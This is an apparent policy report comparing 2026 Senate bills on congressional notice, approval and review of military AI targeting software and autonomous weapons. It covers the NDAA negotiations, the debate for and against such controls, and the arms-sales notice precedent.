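For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary could ask Congress for permission under section 8 of S. 4656. He would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and set out the limits on the autonomous weapon's use and the human judgement involved. The request would also include a plan to prevent unintended escalation and a legal opinion from the department's General Counsel on how the weapon would distinguish military targets from civilians. It would not have to include test results, although those would show members whether the safeguards work.

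The weapon could go into the field only if Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. The bill sets deadlines for considering one:

1. A member has 30 days from the Secretary's request to introduce the resolution.
2. The armed services committee of that chamber has 20 calendar days to report it. After that, the resolution goes to the floor calendar without the committee's agreement.
3. In the Senate, any member can move to take it up. Senators cannot debate that motion, and debate on the resolution itself ends after 10 hours.

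The resolution could therefore take up to 50 days to reach the Senate floor, where opponents could not filibuster it. The bill sets no matching floor procedure for the House, so House leaders could keep a resolution off the floor indefinitely. Under an approval requirement, that would be enough to stop the weapon. No member has to introduce a resolution, and if none does within 30 days, the Secretary would have to submit another request to use the fast procedure.

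Section 8 also sets conflicting requirements for the wording of the resolution. One paragraph requires the resolution to name the weapon and the authorised missions. The next prescribes the exact text, which has a single blank, for the date of the Secretary's request. A resolution with the prescribed text would therefore omit the weapon and the missions, and adding them would disqualify it from the fast procedure. Congress could easily fix this by adding a blank for each.

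Permission for a weapon would lapse after three years, and Congress would then have to reconsider it. To renew the permission, the Secretary would have to certify that the system had stayed within its approved limits. No other approval in S. 4656 has an expiry date, so an under secretary's approval of targeting software could last indefinitely.

### Slotkin's waiver

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), introduced on 17 March, would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023. Because the bill specifies that date, the rewrite of the directive that President Trump ordered in June could not loosen this legal standard.

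S. 4113 would let the Secretary of Defense waive the prohibition for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver for up to another year. The Secretary could not delegate the decision. The waiver would lift the underlying requirement of human judgement, whereas the directive lets a deputy waive a review procedure.

To do so, he would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver. He would also have to certify in writing that the system was no more likely than trained human operators, doing an equivalent job in equivalent conditions, to produce a result its commander did not intend. Of the four Senate bills, only S. 4113 includes a measurable standard of this kind.

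That standard could be difficult to meet quickly. If trained operators misidentify three targets in 100, a test of the weapon would need 99 independent trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was no higher. Testers would also need a reliable error rate for the human operators, measured under the same conditions. The bill does not set a confidence level, so the Secretary could rely on a smaller test, and the committees would have to decide whether to trust the result.

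Congress would receive the certification within five days after a waiver for development, and again after a waiver for fielding. It would also receive a notice within five days of a substantial change to the system's algorithms, missions, environment or targets. The notices would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Five days is much shorter than the 30 days current law allows for reporting a waiver of senior review, but a commander could still use the weapon before Congress heard about it.

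S. 4113 does nothing comparable for software that only recommends targets. Its waiver and notice rules apply to autonomous weapons.

### Coons and Reed's verification

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Coons and Reed, would make it policy to maximise the military's use of AI and would also require by law that the AI be reviewed. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would verify a system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. This review would start earlier than the directive's, which lets researchers build early prototypes without approval. But it would depend on one official, whose job includes promoting new technology, and would remove the policy and acquisition chiefs from the decision.

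Each verification would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. Weapons that officials had approved or exempted under the directive would also need verification under the new law. S. 4656, by contrast, has no rule for systems already in use.

It is unclear whether the Coons–Reed bill applies to targeting software. The review covers any "artificial intelligence capability", a term the bill does not define, and applies to systems used by analysts as well as weapon operators. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A stand-alone program that recommends targets seems to fit both the review's scope and this exemption. The bill also exempts cyber capabilities that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal, which would exclude much of what S. 4656 would regulate.

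The Secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the four congressional defense committees, and the exemption would apply only if none of them objected within 30 days.

A single committee could therefore decide whether a statutory requirement applied to a weapon. That closely resembles the legislative veto the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha*. A court would probably refuse to enforce a committee's objection, and would then have to decide whether the exemption could stand without the committees' power to object. If it could, the Secretary would have more freedom than the sponsors intended. The department might respect an objection anyway, since two of the committees control its funding.

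The bill lets the under secretary "temporarily waive" an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. This appears to be a drafting error, and the drafters may have meant no longer than one year. As written, the waiver has no maximum length.

Otherwise, Congress would learn about the reviews through an annual report due each 31 January until 2037.

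### Schiff's joint review

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), introduced on 8 June, would turn much of the existing senior review into law. The same groups of three top officials would have to jointly verify a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A variant would need a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ" from those the officials had approved.

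The bill narrows one of the directive's main exemptions. A supervised weapon that defends a base would need review if its engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The officials would have to certify that it could distinguish military targets from civilians there. A separate exception for urgent defence against incoming missiles and drones could still exempt many such weapons, provided nobody was foreseeably at risk of death or serious injury.

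S. 4697 would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". It would allow, but not require, testing of whether operators have enough time to reject the machine's suggestions. This is the closest any of the four bills comes to addressing the problem of an officer who has ten seconds per target. The bill would exempt software that isn't a weapon system and systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets.

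The department would report twice a year to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees on serious incidents and on weapons that did not comply with the law, but it would not have to tell Congress before fielding a weapon. The Secretary would also review existing systems and attest that they comply within about a year of enactment.

If the Secretary could not attest that a system complied, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. However, the same paragraph also calls for any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", so it is unclear whether a commander who depended on the weapon could keep using it while it was being fixed.

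| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who approves | When Congress hears | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656, section 3 | Deploying a high-consequence application; notice only for the first deployment in a category | One official of at least under secretary or vice chairman rank | 15 days before | Notice up to 48 hours after, in extraordinary circumstances |
| S. 4656, section 6(f) | Fielding an excepted autonomous weapon or a semi-autonomous one | The Secretary certifies | 30 days before | None for urgency |
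| S. 4656, section 8 | Fielding any other autonomous weapon | Congress, by joint resolution of approval | When the Secretary requests permission | None for urgency |
| S. 4113 | Waiving the human-judgement requirement for a lethal autonomous weapon | The Secretary personally | Within 5 days after the waiver | None |
| Coons–Reed bill | Prototyping or development, then fielding | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Annual report; 30 days' notice for an unmonitored weapon | Supervised defence against equipment, non-lethal cyber, non-weapons |
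| S. 4697 | Development, then fielding, of certain AI-enabled weapons | Three top officials jointly | Reports twice a year | Semi-autonomous weapons, much local defence, cyber, non-weapons |

### One targeting program on four timelines

A hypothetical program merges drone video with intercepted communications and ranks buildings for attack. It runs on a screen at a headquarters, and an officer decides which buildings to strike. A unit first uses it on a real mission on 1 September. The three timelines under S. 4656 also assume that Congress enacted the bill on the previous 1 January, that the Secretary designated the categories by the end of June, and that this program is the first in its category. The last timeline involves a second program, from a different company, that the unit first uses on 1 October.

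| Step | Current law | S. 4656, ordinary use | S. 4656, urgent use | S. 4656, second program in the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | None | By 17 August | None | None |
| Senior official's written approval | Not required | Before the first mission | Before the first mission | Before the first mission |
| First mission | 1 September | 1 September | 1 September | 1 October |
| Notice after use | None | None | By 3 September | None |
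| Next scheduled briefing | None specific to this program | By 1 January | By 1 January | By 1 January |

Current law leaves the decision largely to the unit and the service that supplies it. The program is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior review, and none of the three existing reporting duties applies. Members of Congress could learn about the program by asking, through an audit or from the press, possibly long after it was first used in a strike.

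S. 4656 would ordinarily give the armed services committees 15 days' notice, though in this example the notice would arrive during the August recess. The bill does not require the official to sign before the Secretary sends the notice. If the tests were far enough along to summarise, the Secretary could send the notice on 17 August and the official could sign on 31 August, which would give members a chance to question the official before the decision. If the official signed first, members would be asking the department to reverse a decision it had already made.

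If the use were urgent, the committees would not have to be told until 3 September. By then, the unit might have used the program to choose hundreds of targets, and Congress would have lost its chance to object in advance. To approve the program, the official would still have to ensure that the department had completed the eight tasks, so urgency would not, at least on paper, remove the need to test it.

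The two controls differ most for the second program, where only written approval would reliably apply. The committees would not be entitled to notice of the program, even if it were less accurate than the first and recommended targets in a different country. The annual briefing might mention it, but the bill only requires the briefing to cover how the department is implementing the rules, not to list every approved system.

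Small engineering changes would lead to very different legal requirements. If the company put its program inside a missile that attacked only the building an officer had chosen, the missile would be semi-autonomous. The Secretary would have to certify it to the congressional defense committees by 2 August, with no exception for urgent cases. If the missile chose the building itself, it would need an act of Congress. In both cases the program would choose buildings from the same data, and it might make the same mistakes as the version on the headquarters screen.

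### The annual defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own. Their sponsors' best chance is usually to add them to the NDAA, which Congress has to negotiate each year. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that this year's final version may become a main vehicle for technology and national security provisions that cannot pass on their own.

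The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800, its version of the FY2027 NDAA, by 44 votes to 12, but the full House passed it by only 216 to 212 on 22 July. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, describes the House vote as largely party-line. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version, S. 4784, by 18 votes to 9 and reported it on 15 June, less than two weeks after Gillibrand introduced S. 4656. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up S. 4784, short of the 60 votes needed. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November.

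Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise since September. Holland & Knight's list of the main disputes includes total spending, restrictions on military action against Iran, acquisition reform and stock buybacks by defence companies, but not approval or notice for military AI. Greenberg Traurig identifies one unresolved difference over autonomous systems, a Senate proposal to authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would organise the military's drone programmes, but the proposal would not by itself require anyone to approve or report them.

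Such lists can leave out provisions that both chambers wrote in the same way, minor provisions that will not hold up a deal, and ideas that neither committee adopted. The absence of AI oversight from these lists therefore does not show that negotiators have agreed on it, or that any of the duties in S. 4656 or the other three bills are part of the NDAA.

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, filed a motion to advance a shell bill, an empty measure to which leaders can later add an agreed text. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the bill could combine the NDAA with a temporary extension of government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Thune said that the NDAA had "come together" in a way that could pass if it had a bill to carry it. In November, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine,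 a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, also expected the NDAA and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time".

Combining the bills could help an AI provision survive, because few members would reject a whole package over that provision. It could also delay the provision for reasons unrelated to AI. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that, as of 3 December, it was uncertain whether Trump and House Republicans would accept limits on military action against Iran. Legal 500 also quotes Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, as doubting whether Trump would sign a compromise NDAA. Trump vetoed the FY2021 NDAA, and Congress overrode the veto.

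If Congress does not enact an NDAA before 3 January 2027, H.R. 8800, S. 4784 and the four Senate bills on military AI will expire. The existing duties to report waivers and changes to the directive would remain law. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Greenberg Traurig identifies Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. As chair, he would have far more influence over the FY2028 NDAA than he had over this year's, and one of the four AI bills is his.

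## Who favours these controls, and who finds them too slow or too weak

The dispute over these controls is less partisan than the list of sponsors suggests. On 10 June 2026 the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the FY2027 NDAA, whose rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would write the existing review process into law, ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) lists tests, operator training and an incident repository among the committee's other safeguards, but no counterpart to Senator Gillibrand's 15-day notice.

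Senators of both parties evidently accept some law on the subject, although this is only committee text. They and their critics disagree more sharply about who should be able to refuse a deployment and how long the military should have to wait for an answer.

### The case for a statute

Supporters of legislation object that the Pentagon sets its own limits and can change them. President Trump's June memorandum gave the department only 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, and a secretary who disliked senior review could drop it just as quickly. If the law required the review, the secretary would have to persuade both chambers of Congress first.

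A bipartisan House bill would also write the department's requirement for human judgement into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (17 July 2026). In Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, Becca Wasser, who leads defence research at Bloomberg Economics, described Gillibrand's bill as codifying long-standing norms and possibly checking the Pentagon's "full embrace of AI and private companies".

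Gillibrand warned in her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2 June 2026) that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", which could make everyone less safe. She said she did not want to stifle progress. On 22 October, Allison McManus called on Congress to use the FY2027 NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

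*AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill by her office, makes the clearest argument for written approval. It holds that the level at which the military places a decision determines who is accountable for an order to use lethal force. A captain who may release a weapon on his own authority answers for the result, but if the Secretary of Defense has to sign, he cannot later blame the captain for having the weapon. The argument assumes that someone will hold the signer to account.

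Slotkin does not think these controls would slow adoption. Her summary begins by urging the department to field AI "at speed and at scale", but she also complained in a 17 March statement that Congress was "behind" in setting limits (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). Eric Gastfriend, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly criticised a draft NDAA for doing too little to speed up useful AI and for containing too few safeguards.

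His group would also intervene earlier than Gillibrand would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that AI systems demonstrate their reliability and capacity for oversight before the department awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" by the time a system is in the field. If that is right, an under secretary who first sees a program shortly before deployment must either accept a design that operators cannot properly supervise or refuse one the military has already paid for.

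Many supporters think the February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, showed what was at stake. *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, attributes the strike to the United States and puts the death toll at at least 168. The committee says more than 160 members of Congress have demanded answers. Gillibrand asked for an investigation that would cover whether AI helped select the target.

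The Minab strike is a strong argument for telling Congress more, but a weaker one for requiring senior officials to approve software. No official finding has blamed an AI error. By July, according to Just Security, the latest reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. In that case, the strike might still have gone ahead with an excellent targeting program that an under secretary had approved months earlier.

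### The case for speed

The administration's main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* of 21 July 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget opposed section 1524 of the House NDAA, which would require the Pentagon to extend its weapons policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The office called the requirement "overly bureaucratic" and predicted that it would slow the fielding of capabilities that "will save American lives".

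If a review holds up a counter-drone system for a month, a base that needed it goes without that protection for a month. If an approved system kills the wrong people, an investigation will probably follow, but hardly anyone will investigate the deaths that a delayed system might have prevented. Officials who worry only about harm from the systems they approve will therefore tend to be too cautious. But the budget office did not name a system that review had delayed or estimate how many deaths the new rules would cause.

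It also objected that a degree of "human involvement" is hard to define or measure. This criticism is fair, because a department can record how many seconds an officer spent on each target, but the figure won't show whether he examined the intelligence or just waited before clicking. The difficulty is a reason to choose measures carefully, and perhaps to test operators with deliberate errors, rather than to measure nothing.

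Defence officials have not publicly argued that the current directive is good enough. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, told a Senate hearing on 19 May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had asked him whether the department's rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

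Michael cited enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran. He told the subcommittee that the United States wants machines that can hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz by themselves, and an interceptor in space that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. These uses carry different risks, and Michael expects the policy to change more often as weapons and threats change. He and the supporters of a statute agree that the rules can change quickly, but he considers this an advantage. Slotkin's bill would remove much of that flexibility by tying the department to the directive's January 2023 text.

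Commanders also want discretion in the field. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, on AI tools that let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cooper added that people remained responsible for decisions to use force. On this view, the commander is already the accountable human, who knows the battlefield better than an under secretary in Washington and answers for his orders under military law.

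Defense Secretary Hegseth has been more combative. NOTUS reported that in January he promised to judge AI models by whether they were accurate and relevant to the mission, without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". This standard fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic better than a dispute with Congress, because it covers only lawful uses. If Congress enacted S. 4656, deploying a targeting program without the required approval would no longer be lawful.

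Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) calls the bill "laudable" but cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope". The article concludes that either the safeguards or the military's ambitions will have to give way.

That conflict comes from the bill's requirement for accountable people who can override the system in practice. The signature requirement does not cause it, because an under secretary would approve the program once, not each of its 5,000 targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a court filing that software including xAI's Grok model helped forces send 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes, day and night. Several teams could share the work, but each target would still need someone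 with the time and information to reject it.

### Approval as a licence

Other critics think the bills would restrain the Pentagon too little. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, asked why Congress would regulate military AI and then let an official like Michael approve it. Michael, a former Uber executive and strong advocate of AI in warfare, would be senior enough to sign under S. 4656.

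If the approver already wants the technology, his signature may protect the program more than it tests it. An officer who doubts the software will find it harder to object once a top official has declared that it meets the law's requirements. After an accident, the department can cite the signed document as proof that it was careful. González therefore considers it misleading to suggest the bill would "prohibit" military use of AI.

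González is right about targeting software, which the bill would allow with approval, but not about nuclear targeting and launch, which it would ban outright. The Secretary could also choose a more sceptical official than Michael to sign for other uses. González's objection is stronger against the Coons–Reed bill, which gives the job of verifying systems to Michael's post, than against the directive, which requires three signatures.

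John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that Congress should have to vote to approve the use of systems that could kill civilians with little human intervention, instead of relying on waivers and reports. S. 4656 requires such a vote for most autonomous weapons but not for software that recommends targets. Congress could hardly vote on every program of that kind, so Chappell's approach would leave most of the AI that militaries already use under some weaker control.

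Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association was more favourable. He considered the exceptions in the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to justify them credibly. But he conceded that the department would find a way around Congress if it was determined to. González also asked whether people who broke the law would face more than a reprimand. He has good reason to worry, since S. 4656 has no penalty for a late or missing notice.

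According to a July article in Just Security that Chappell co-wrote, the Senate bills do not settle how much time, information and independence a human operator needs to provide the intended safeguard. An officer may approve hundreds of recommendations without seeing the assumptions behind any of them. People also tend to trust automated advice, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it.

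The article gives an example from early tests of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. These figures are too old to show how well Maven works today, but they illustrate what a single approval could miss. An official who had seen only results from clear weather would have approved the system without knowing that it was wrong much more often in snow.

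Chappell and his co-author also object that the bills mostly monitor machines rather than their effects on people. None of the Senate proposals systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before deployment. A program could pass its technical tests and lower the error rate per strike, yet kill more civilians in total because it helps commanders strike ten times as many targets. For example, 100 strikes with an error rate of 1 in 100 produce about one mistaken strike, while 1,000 strikes with an error rate of 1 in 200 produce about five.

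Budget cuts could also weaken any testing requirement. The Senate committee's text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that systems work under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

### The commander-in-chief objection

The executive branch argues that Congress cannot use notice requirements to direct or delay military operations, because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief. This objection would apply even to a fast and effective rule.

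When President Trump signed the FY2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, he named five sections that require a certification, notification or report before certain military or diplomatic actions. He said he would read them as covering only actions for which advance notice was "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers, and described this as the executive branch's long-standing understanding (The White House, *Statement by the President*, 2025).

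In July 2026 the administration opposed section 903 of the House NDAA, which would require plans and analysis 60 days before the Pentagon changed a regional command. The Office of Management and Budget warned that the delay could jeopardise national security by restricting how the President allocates deployed forces, and said the section infringed on his role as commander in chief.

The administration opposed section 1524, the AI provision in the same bill, only on practical grounds. Unlike section 903, which would make the department wait, section 1524 would make it write a policy. The administration could well extend its argument about waiting to the 15-day notice in S. 4656, though a 15-day wait with an exception for emergencies is easier to defend than a 60-day wait.

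Opponents of the broad executive view can point to the same Constitution, which gives Congress the power to raise armies and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation". In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. He also thought Congress's rules for the forces could affect even command functions "to some unknown extent".

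In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), the law professors David Barron and Martin Lederman found little evidence from the founding period that Congress is barred from regulating how the military conducts a campaign. But they accepted that Congress cannot give the final decision to an officer outside the President's control. A rule requiring an under secretary's signature seems compatible with that limit, since the President can dismiss the under secretary.

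S. 4656 mostly regulates which weapons the army may have, and deciding that resembles raising and equipping an army, which is Congress's job. Its constitutional position is therefore stronger than that of a law requiring notice before each strike, because deciding whether to attack a particular bridge tonight is much closer to command. The executive branch does not fully accept this distinction. In the December statement, Trump also objected to provisions that restrict his control over the "materiel" he thinks a mission needs.

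The statement could also affect what a notice contains. Trump claimed authority to withhold information whose disclosure could impair national security or the executive's internal deliberations. A future notice might therefore arrive on time but omit the test results or the reasons for an approval. He did not name section 1061, which requires waivers of senior review to be reported, but his lists were not exhaustive.

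The executive may not need to win this argument in court. It can decide that advance notice is not feasible and deploy the system, and Congress would then have to find a plaintiff with standing to challenge the decision.

### Disagreements over facts and over values

Some participants in the debate oppose letting machines make certain decisions, however well the machines perform. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who supports the House bill, said in a press release quoted by Axios that no machine should have the power to decide to kill a person on its own. Pope Leo XIV has called it "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to AI. The feeling extends beyond the administration's critics. In May, Vice President JD Vance urged Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers, according to NOTUS.

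Slotkin argues from both principle and performance. Her summary calls for keeping some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits" of AI, but her bill would let the Secretary waive the rule for lethal autonomous weapons if a system made no more errors than trained operators. The Senate committee adopted her prohibition and dropped the waiver.

People also disagree about how much extra risk American troops should accept to protect foreign civilians, and about whether the president or Congress should have the last word on a new kind of weapon. These are disagreements about values, which the record of past programmes cannot settle.

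But Gillibrand and the budget office both claim to be protecting American service members, and each predicts that the other's approach will get more of them killed. At least one of those predictions is wrong. Congress and the military have decades of experience with notice and written approval for other dangerous activities, and that experience bears on six factual questions:

- **Does notice give Congress any hold over the executive?** Supporters expect that officials who must explain a deployment will be more careful about it. Klare's concession suggests that a determined department could send the notice and carry on.
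- **Does a signature create responsibility?** Slotkin's argument depends on senior officials answering for what they approve. González doubts that anyone would face serious consequences.
- **Does a higher approver change which strikes go ahead?** A senior official may see risks that a unit has missed, or may approve nearly everything because he shares its goals and knows less about the target.
- **What does approval cost in speed?** The budget office predicts a cost in lives. To check this, one would need to know how long approvals take and whether the military could have prepared them in advance.
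- **Can controls on a system help when an operation takes minutes?** Nobody can consult Washington while a missile is 90 seconds into its flight. Testing and limits set beforehand might still prevent a mistake, if they anticipate the situation that arises.
- **Does approval survive software updates?** An approval rests on tests of one version, which engineers may soon replace.

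## Does advance notice let Congress stop anything? Arms sales and withheld money

Presidents have had to notify Congress of large arms sales since 1974, so these sales are the longest test of whether advance notice can stop something the executive wants to do. Congress has never blocked a sale through a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). But members' objections have changed some sales and delayed others, often without a vote.

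### How section 36 works

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act covers weapons that the US government sells to other governments and weapons that American companies export under a State Department licence. If a sale is large enough, the President must formally notify the Speaker of the House and the two foreign affairs committees, and the government must then wait before making a binding offer or issuing the licence.

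| Buyer | Wait (calendar days) | Major defence equipment | Other defence articles and services | Design and construction, in government sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 15 | $25 million or more | $100 million or more | $300 million or more |
| All other buyers | 30 | $14 million or more | $50 million or more | $200 million or more |

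The wait continues during a recess.

The committees usually hear about a sale well before the formal notice. The Defense Department promised in a February 1976 letter to send them preliminary, classified notices, and the practice has continued since. Under "tiered review", the version the State Department adopted in 2012, the committees learn of a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. The two stages together give them at least 35 days to consider a sale to Israel and at least 50 for one to Saudi Arabia.

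During the informal stage, a member with serious concerns can place a *hold* on the sale. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department generally does not send the formal notice during a hold, but that it may. The hold is a custom, and no statute requires the department to respect it.

Once the formal notice arrives, members can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Supporters in the Senate can force a vote on whether to take it up. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported the resolution within 10 days, any senator who favours it can move to remove it from the committee. Debate on the resolution is limited to 10 hours. The act provides no similar way to remove a resolution from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so a chair who supports the President can decline to advance it.

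The President can skip the wait by stating in the formal notice that an emergency requires an immediate sale. He has to describe the emergency and justify the decision in detail, but Congress does not have to agree that an emergency exists. Congress still receives the notice before the sale goes through. The urgent exception in S. 4656 would be looser, because notice could arrive after deployment.

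### The votes that Congress lost

In 1981 President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar to track planes at long range. At that time the two chambers of Congress could stop a sale by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. The House voted against the sale on 14 October. Reagan then made written commitments to Congress about the sale, and on 28 October the Senate vote to block it failed. A 1985 law required him to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that those commitments had been met. Reagan had good reason to make them, because a simple majority in the Senate could have stopped the sale.

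The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* ended that kind of resolution, and Congress replaced it with one that the President can veto. A proposed missile sale to Saudi Arabia tested the new procedure in 1986. On 8 April Reagan formally proposed selling 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. On 6 May the Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House did the same the next day, 356 to 62.

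Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and promised in a letter the same day to drop the Stingers. On 5 June, 66 senators voted to override the veto, one short of two thirds, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead. Congress had still removed the most controversial weapon from the sale, and Reagan had probably needed that concession to win the 34 votes that sustained his veto.

Large majorities in both chambers opposed the sale and the law gave them a fast procedure, but they did not finish voting until 7 May, 29 days after the formal notice and just inside the 30-day period. The override vote came four weeks after that period ended. Under a 15-day notice, the sale could have gone through before either chamber voted.

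In 2019 Congress voted after the executive had already waived the waiting period. On 24 May Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency covering 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 on 20 June, and the House passed three of them on 17 July. President Trump vetoed those three on 24 July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes on 29 July. Unlike Reagan, Trump did not have to drop any weapons to keep the sales.

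Other attempts ended sooner, when the Senate refused to take resolutions out of committee. It did so in June 2017 on munitions technology for Saudi Arabia, and in December 2020 on armed drones and F-35 fighters for the Emirates. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* on such measures counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions introduced since 1974.

### Sales that changed without a winning vote

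A count of those 274 failed resolutions leaves out the cases in which notice was most likely to work, because those sales never reached a vote. If the State Department expects Congress to object, it can reduce, delay or drop a sale, or ask the buyer for assurances. The sales that do come to a vote are mostly those the President has already decided to fight for, and he usually has the votes to sustain a veto.

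The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition during consultations has affected the timing and content of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing others. The informal stage makes this easier because it is private, so a sale can be reduced without publicly embarrassing the buyer. Tina Kaidanow, then a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that the confidential process lets members raise concerns while protecting relations with the buyer.

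Objections in Congress ended a sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan in 2016, even though opponents had too few votes to prohibit it. A motion to bring a disapproval resolution to the Senate floor failed on 10 March. But members also objected to using American military aid to pay for the aircraft, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. The offer expired in late May without Pakistan accepting it.

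Informal review has clearly had some effect, but nobody can measure it reliably from the public record. Confidentiality helps the two sides bargain, but it also leaves outsiders without a full list of holds, how long they lasted or what the department conceded. A sale might also have been reduced because of the buyer's budget rather than a senator's objection.

### Getting round the committees

Because holds depend on custom, an administration can ignore them and send the formal notice anyway. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warned in 2025 that the second Trump administration's disregard of tiered review was a "serious blow" to one of Congress's few practical means of intervening in arms sales. By March 2026 the administration had bypassed informal review three times to send arms to Israel, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *US Argues 'Emergency'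 of Iran War Means Israel Needs 20,000+ More Bombs* (2026). The Common Dreams article also says the March sale was the first to Israel for which the administration formally declared an emergency. But the Congressional Research Service lists an earlier emergency declaration in February 2025, which the count of three may include.

An emergency declaration removes even the formal wait. Before 2019, presidents used this power for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Administrations of both parties have used it since.

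| Declared | Buyer | What the emergency covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, worth about $8 billion |
| April 2022; April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Ammunition; support for air-defence missiles; three rocket launchers |
| 8 and 29 December 2023 | Israel | Tank rounds; artillery shells and related equipment |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
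| 6 March 2026 | Israel | More than 20,000 bombs, worth about $660 million |
| 19 March 2026 | UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | 11 packages, worth more than $23 billion |
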